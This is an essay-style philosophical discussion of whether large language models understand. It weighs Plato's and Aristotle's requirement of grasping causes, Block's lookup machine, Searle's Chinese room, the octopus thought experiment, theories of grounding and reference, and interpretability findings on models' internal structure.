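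Even without such practice, a modern LLM has trained on far more text than a child hears, and on many tasks with rewards. After this training, the best model can now learn some new games in fewer moves than most people. To find out whether a model needs the innate assumptions that Gopnik and Tenenbaum attribute to children, researchers would have to train one on something like a child's experience, including the chance to take the gears off and see what happens.

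## Whether learned structure amounts to understanding

Plato and Aristotle both thought that knowledge requires grasping the cause, and that being right, even reliably, is not enough. A four-year-old who stops gear A on a toy by removing gear B knows why it stopped. LLMs are often right, and some networks are right because they have learned the rule behind the answers. Whether that counts as understanding depends on what understanding requires.

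### What Plato and Aristotle required

In the *Meno* (97a–98a), Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never travelled it but has a correct opinion about which way it goes. Both get people there. But correct opinions, Socrates says, are like the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. A correct opinion becomes knowledge when the person who holds it ties it down by "reasoning about the cause".

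By this standard, the boy in the geometry lesson does not yet know how to double a square. Socrates says (85c) that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that he will have knowledge once someone has asked him the same questions many times and in many ways. *Is learning with ChatGPT really learning?* (2024) reports the scholar Myles Burnyeat's view that knowledge, for Plato, involves understanding rather than justification. It concludes that LLMs fall short of Plato's standard, partly because the associations between their tokens come from the opinions of fallible people, not from the Forms. A reader who doubts that the Forms exist can ignore that reason and still ask whether an LLM grasps causes.

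Aristotle says in the *Posterior Analytics* (I.2) that people know a fact in the strict sense when they know its cause and know that it could not be otherwise. His example (I.13) is that planets are near and, unlike stars, do not twinkle. Someone can correctly infer that planets are near from their steady light, but the steady light does not make them near. The reverse inference, from nearness to steady light, explains why the light is steady.

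Either direction of inference works for prediction, but the difference appears when conditions change. Astronomers now explain that stars twinkle because air currents disturb their points of light more than they disturb the tiny disc of a planet. Stars don't twinkle above the atmosphere, so someone who had learned only that steady lights are near would wrongly conclude that the stars an astronaut sees are near.

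Aristotle's requirement of necessity is too strict for most everyday understanding. A mechanic can understand that a car won't start because its battery is dead, even though the battery could easily have been charged. But Aristotle and Plato both also require knowing why something is true, and it is reasonable to require that of a machine.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that LLMs understand can start from this demand.

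1. To understand a subject, a system must get its answers from the causes or rules behind the facts.
2. Some LLMs do this for some subjects, using internal structure that matches those causes or rules.
3. That structure is about those subjects and does not merely resemble them.
4. Understanding requires nothing else.
5. Therefore these LLMs understand these subjects.

Some philosophers would not require premise 1. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever hold that if people's ordinary, reliable practice is to say that an LLM answered a question, they are justified in attributing to it the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. On that view, nobody needs to look inside the model. A well-known thought experiment about an imaginary machine suggests that looking inside is necessary.

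### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by searching a database of all possible exchanges for a suitable reply. It would pass any conversational test of limited length, yet it seems to understand nothing, because the people who filled the database did all the thinking. Nobody could build it, since an alphabet of 30 characters allows 30⁵⁵, or about 10⁸¹, different strings of just 55 characters, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle to show that correct behaviour does not prove understanding.

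The machine lacks structure because, like a table of sums, it has a separate entry for every case, so a mistake in one would not affect the others. Evidence of internal structure in LLMs is therefore the right kind of reply to the claim that they work this way. Millière and Buckner add that LLMs write text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. The small transformer that learned to add by rotating angles even lost the answers it had memorised.

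An LLM can still be partly a lookup table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues removed model components that matter only for a few specific inputs. The models became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a given passage. Block's objection may therefore apply to some of a model's answers but not others.

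### The man in the room

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) is harder to answer. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that no computer understands anything just by running a program, since the man does everything a computer would do and still doesn't understand a word of the questions or answers.

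Evidence that LLMs learn structure does not answer Searle's Chinese room argument, because the rulebook can contain any amount of structure. It could even contain the weights of an LLM. The notes that the man in the room makes while following it might contain a perfect map of Beijing, and he would still not know any Chinese.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a brain may understand English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work entirely in his head, and would still not understand. But it is hard to trust intuitions about a man who can memorise 7 billion numbers and calculate with them for centuries. The usual reply weakens Searle's argument, but it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands.

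The room might lack a connection between the characters and the things they stand for. Searle considered attaching cameras and mechanical arms, and objected that the man would only be getting more symbols. The room might also lack experience. People are confident that the man doesn't understand Chinese because, if he did, he would notice. This makes the argument mainly a challenge to premise 4. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, complain that Searle doesn't explain what understanding is. In the sense Plato and Aristotle had in mind, understanding is a grasp of why things are so. This differs from consciousness, which a system has if there is anything it is like to be that system. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus that current LLMs are unlikely to be conscious. Anyone who thinks that understanding has to be felt will reject premise 4, whatever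 researchers find inside a model.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about language models in 2020. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has learned the form of the language without the meaning, because nothing connects its signal for "coconut" to coconuts.

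They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when someone asked how to build something unfamiliar, such as a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that LLMs often answer such questions plausibly, and in their version of the story the castaways might never notice the change. The objection is then only about grounding, so it challenges premise 3.

Internal structure answers only part of the question of whether a model understands. The octopus might keep track of who has run out of food, much as the Othello network keeps track of the board. Its internal states would then match the situation on the islands, but the match would not settle what those states are about. Four points on a circle can represent the seasons, but they could equally represent compass directions, with north opposite south and next to east and west, so something besides the pattern has to make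 it a representation of the seasons.

### Meaning from a network of concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning does not depend on reference in this way. According to Millière and Buckner, Piantadosi and Hill think a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. To understand it, a person has to know that the machine would run forever without fuel, and that physics rules it out. Texts contain plenty of evidence about such relations, so an LLM could learn them by reading. If this view is right, the octopus need not be missing anything.

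The view is most convincing for words like "and". Someone who can infer "it is cold" and "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet", and can infer the combined sentence from those two, seems to know everything about what "and" means. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an LLM's representations of such words may be as meaningful as they can be.

The problem of the circle returns with "winter". More text helps, because "winter" appears with "snow" and "short days" in a way that "north" does not. But the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that, given enough objects of any kind, someone can always define relations among them that copy a given pattern. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a network of concepts needs some further link to the world to describe this world rather than something else with the same structure.

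Millière and Buckner describe other difficulties. If a word's meaning consists of all its connections, a child who learns that whales are mammals changes the meaning of "whale", "mammal" and every word connected to them. Two people would then hardly ever mean the same thing by a word. Block, who also worked on theories of this kind, required the network of concepts to link what a system senses to what it does, but an LLM has no senses or body in any straightforward way. It is also unclear whether predicting that one sentence will follow another amounts to inferring the second from the first.

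These objections are about what fixes the meaning of words. They don't show that relations between concepts are unimportant for understanding. Someone who has only read about batteries understands more about them than someone who can point at one but has no idea what it does.

### Reference from other speakers and from training

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that speakers can refer to things they know almost nothing about. A person who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still talk about Feynman, because she got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that an LLM's words could refer in the same way, as long as the LLM counts as part of the linguistic community.

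Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is not clear that LLMs have intentions. Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Koch thinks designing a model to reproduce past usage substitutes for an intention. Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough. Lederman and Mahowald treat LLMs as cultural technologies whose words inherit their meaning from the people who wrote the training text. But if reference is this easy to achieve, it is poor evidence of understanding, since a printed encyclopedia also refers to Feynman.

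Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more ambitious claim, that a model's internal states can be about the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. A representation may be linked to sensory images, to other words, to a database, to an understanding shared by two speakers, or to the thing itself. Only the last, referential grounding, can make a model's states about the world, because the others connect representations to more representations. Adding cameras would therefore not be enough. In their example, a network that learns to predict recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done is still only predicting recordings.

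In Millière and Buckner's account, referential grounding requires an internal state to carry information about a thing and to have the function of doing so. They illustrate the second requirement with a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If evolution kept this response because it helped frogs catch flies, responding to a bee is an error. If the response instead stood for whatever caused it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken.

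An LLM gets its information about the world through the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is good enough, because most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend entirely on what others have told them. It is harder to explain how the model's states acquire the right function, because next-token prediction rewards a state only for helping to predict text. Their main explanation is the later stage of training, in which people rank a model's answers. If people rank true answers higher, training favours internal states that help the model's answers match the facts. A model that then writes something false has misrepresented the world, not merely failed to predict a token.

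But the frog's problem arises here too. People give high marks to answers that seem true to them, so training favours a false answer when it is more convincing than the true one. The training history therefore fits the function of producing convincing answers at least as well as the function of producing true ones. Automatic checks avoid this problem in programming, where code either passes a test or fails it, but most subjects have no such check.

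Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant but considers the problem unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what success would achieve if it is not meant as evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that it is such evidence, and think grounding may be a crucial step towards understanding but is probably not sufficient for it. For example, a frog's nerve cells may well represent flies without the frog understanding anything about them.

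### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections. They look for mechanisms in LLMs that make such connections and distinguish three kinds of understanding.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions and pictures of one thing | A pattern of activations for the Golden Gate Bridge |
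| State of the world | Different things, through facts about them | The bridge and San Francisco, or the squares of an Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | Modular addition by rotating angles |

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, an LLM made by Anthropic, that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Only that bridge produced the strongest responses. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The pattern therefore affects what the model writes, as a concept affects what a person says.

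Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that a climate model contains jet streams much as the Othello network contains a board. A program could find a jet stream in the simulated winds even though no variable stands for one, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. They reply that the Othello network's board is easy to read from its activations, seems to be laid out like a real board, and affects the network's moves. The board's effect on moves does not distinguish the two cases, because changing the winds that make up a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather.

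A pocket calculator raises a similar problem. It has a general method for addition and correctly adds numbers that nobody has tried on it before, but few people would say that it understands addition. Engineers gave the calculator its method, whereas the transformer discovered its own, but this difference concerns where the methods came from, not what each system can do with them. A better reason to deny that the calculator understands addition is that its method has no connection to anything else. It can't work out whether a waiter has overcharged someone. The small addition network can't do this either, so "principled understanding" overstates what it has. If this is right, premise 4 is false even if understanding doesn't have to be felt, because a system must also be able to connect a rule to other things it knows.

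LLMs can check a restaurant bill, which makes them better candidates for understanding, although their arithmetic is messier. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the answer at roughly 92, others work out its last digit, and together they give 95. They call an LLM a "motley mix" of such mechanisms, some of them shallow. People take shortcuts too, and Millière and Buckner note that they are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from LLMs in their ability to override shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many things.

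Plato and Aristotle would ask whether the model knows why its answer is right. LLMs can usually write an explanation, but it may have little to do with how they got the answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of a model's written reasoning can be unrelated to whether its answer is correct, and that models can even do better after training on nonsensical reasoning. Asking the same thing in many ways, as Socrates suggested, is a better test, especially if some questions change the cause, like the one about the astronaut's stars.

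LLMs have a mixed record on tests like this. Millière and Buckner report that models capable of advanced mathematics could still fail variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The LLMs that Vafa and colleagues tested on orbits mostly failed to apply Newton's law. Beckmann and Queloz wrote that LLMs typically have more trouble than people discovering new principles after training, though GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened that claim, at least for simple games. Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on the model, the subject and the range of questions.

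### Why innateness matters little here

None of the premises is about where the structure came from. Chickens assume that light comes from above, but presumably have no idea why that makes shading a guide to shape. A student who has studied some optics understands why, even though her knowledge is learned and the chickens' assumption is innate. Her own visual system may make the same assumption, and she can also come to understand that assumption by studying it.

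Even Plato did not think that innate opinions were enough for knowledge. The boy's opinions in the *Meno* would become knowledge only once he had tied them down by working out the cause. Plato calls this tying down recollection, so he thought that understanding also comes from within. Aristotle could reject that account of how people come to understand and still require a grasp of the cause, much as Plato did.

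*Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) argues that people and LLMs must have different underlying abilities because they learn so differently. It cites the gap in the amount of data and the fact that sensory experience grounds people's language but not an LLM's. These differences make different abilities likely but do not prove them. One person may work out the rule for addition from examples while another learns it from a teacher, and both can understand it equally well.

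A system's history matters if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that internal states get their function from selection or learning. But as Millière and Buckner explain, either evolution or training can provide that history. On such a theory, a frog's inherited fly detector and a network's learned one could both represent flies. A network whose weights were set by accident would represent nothing, however good its answers were.
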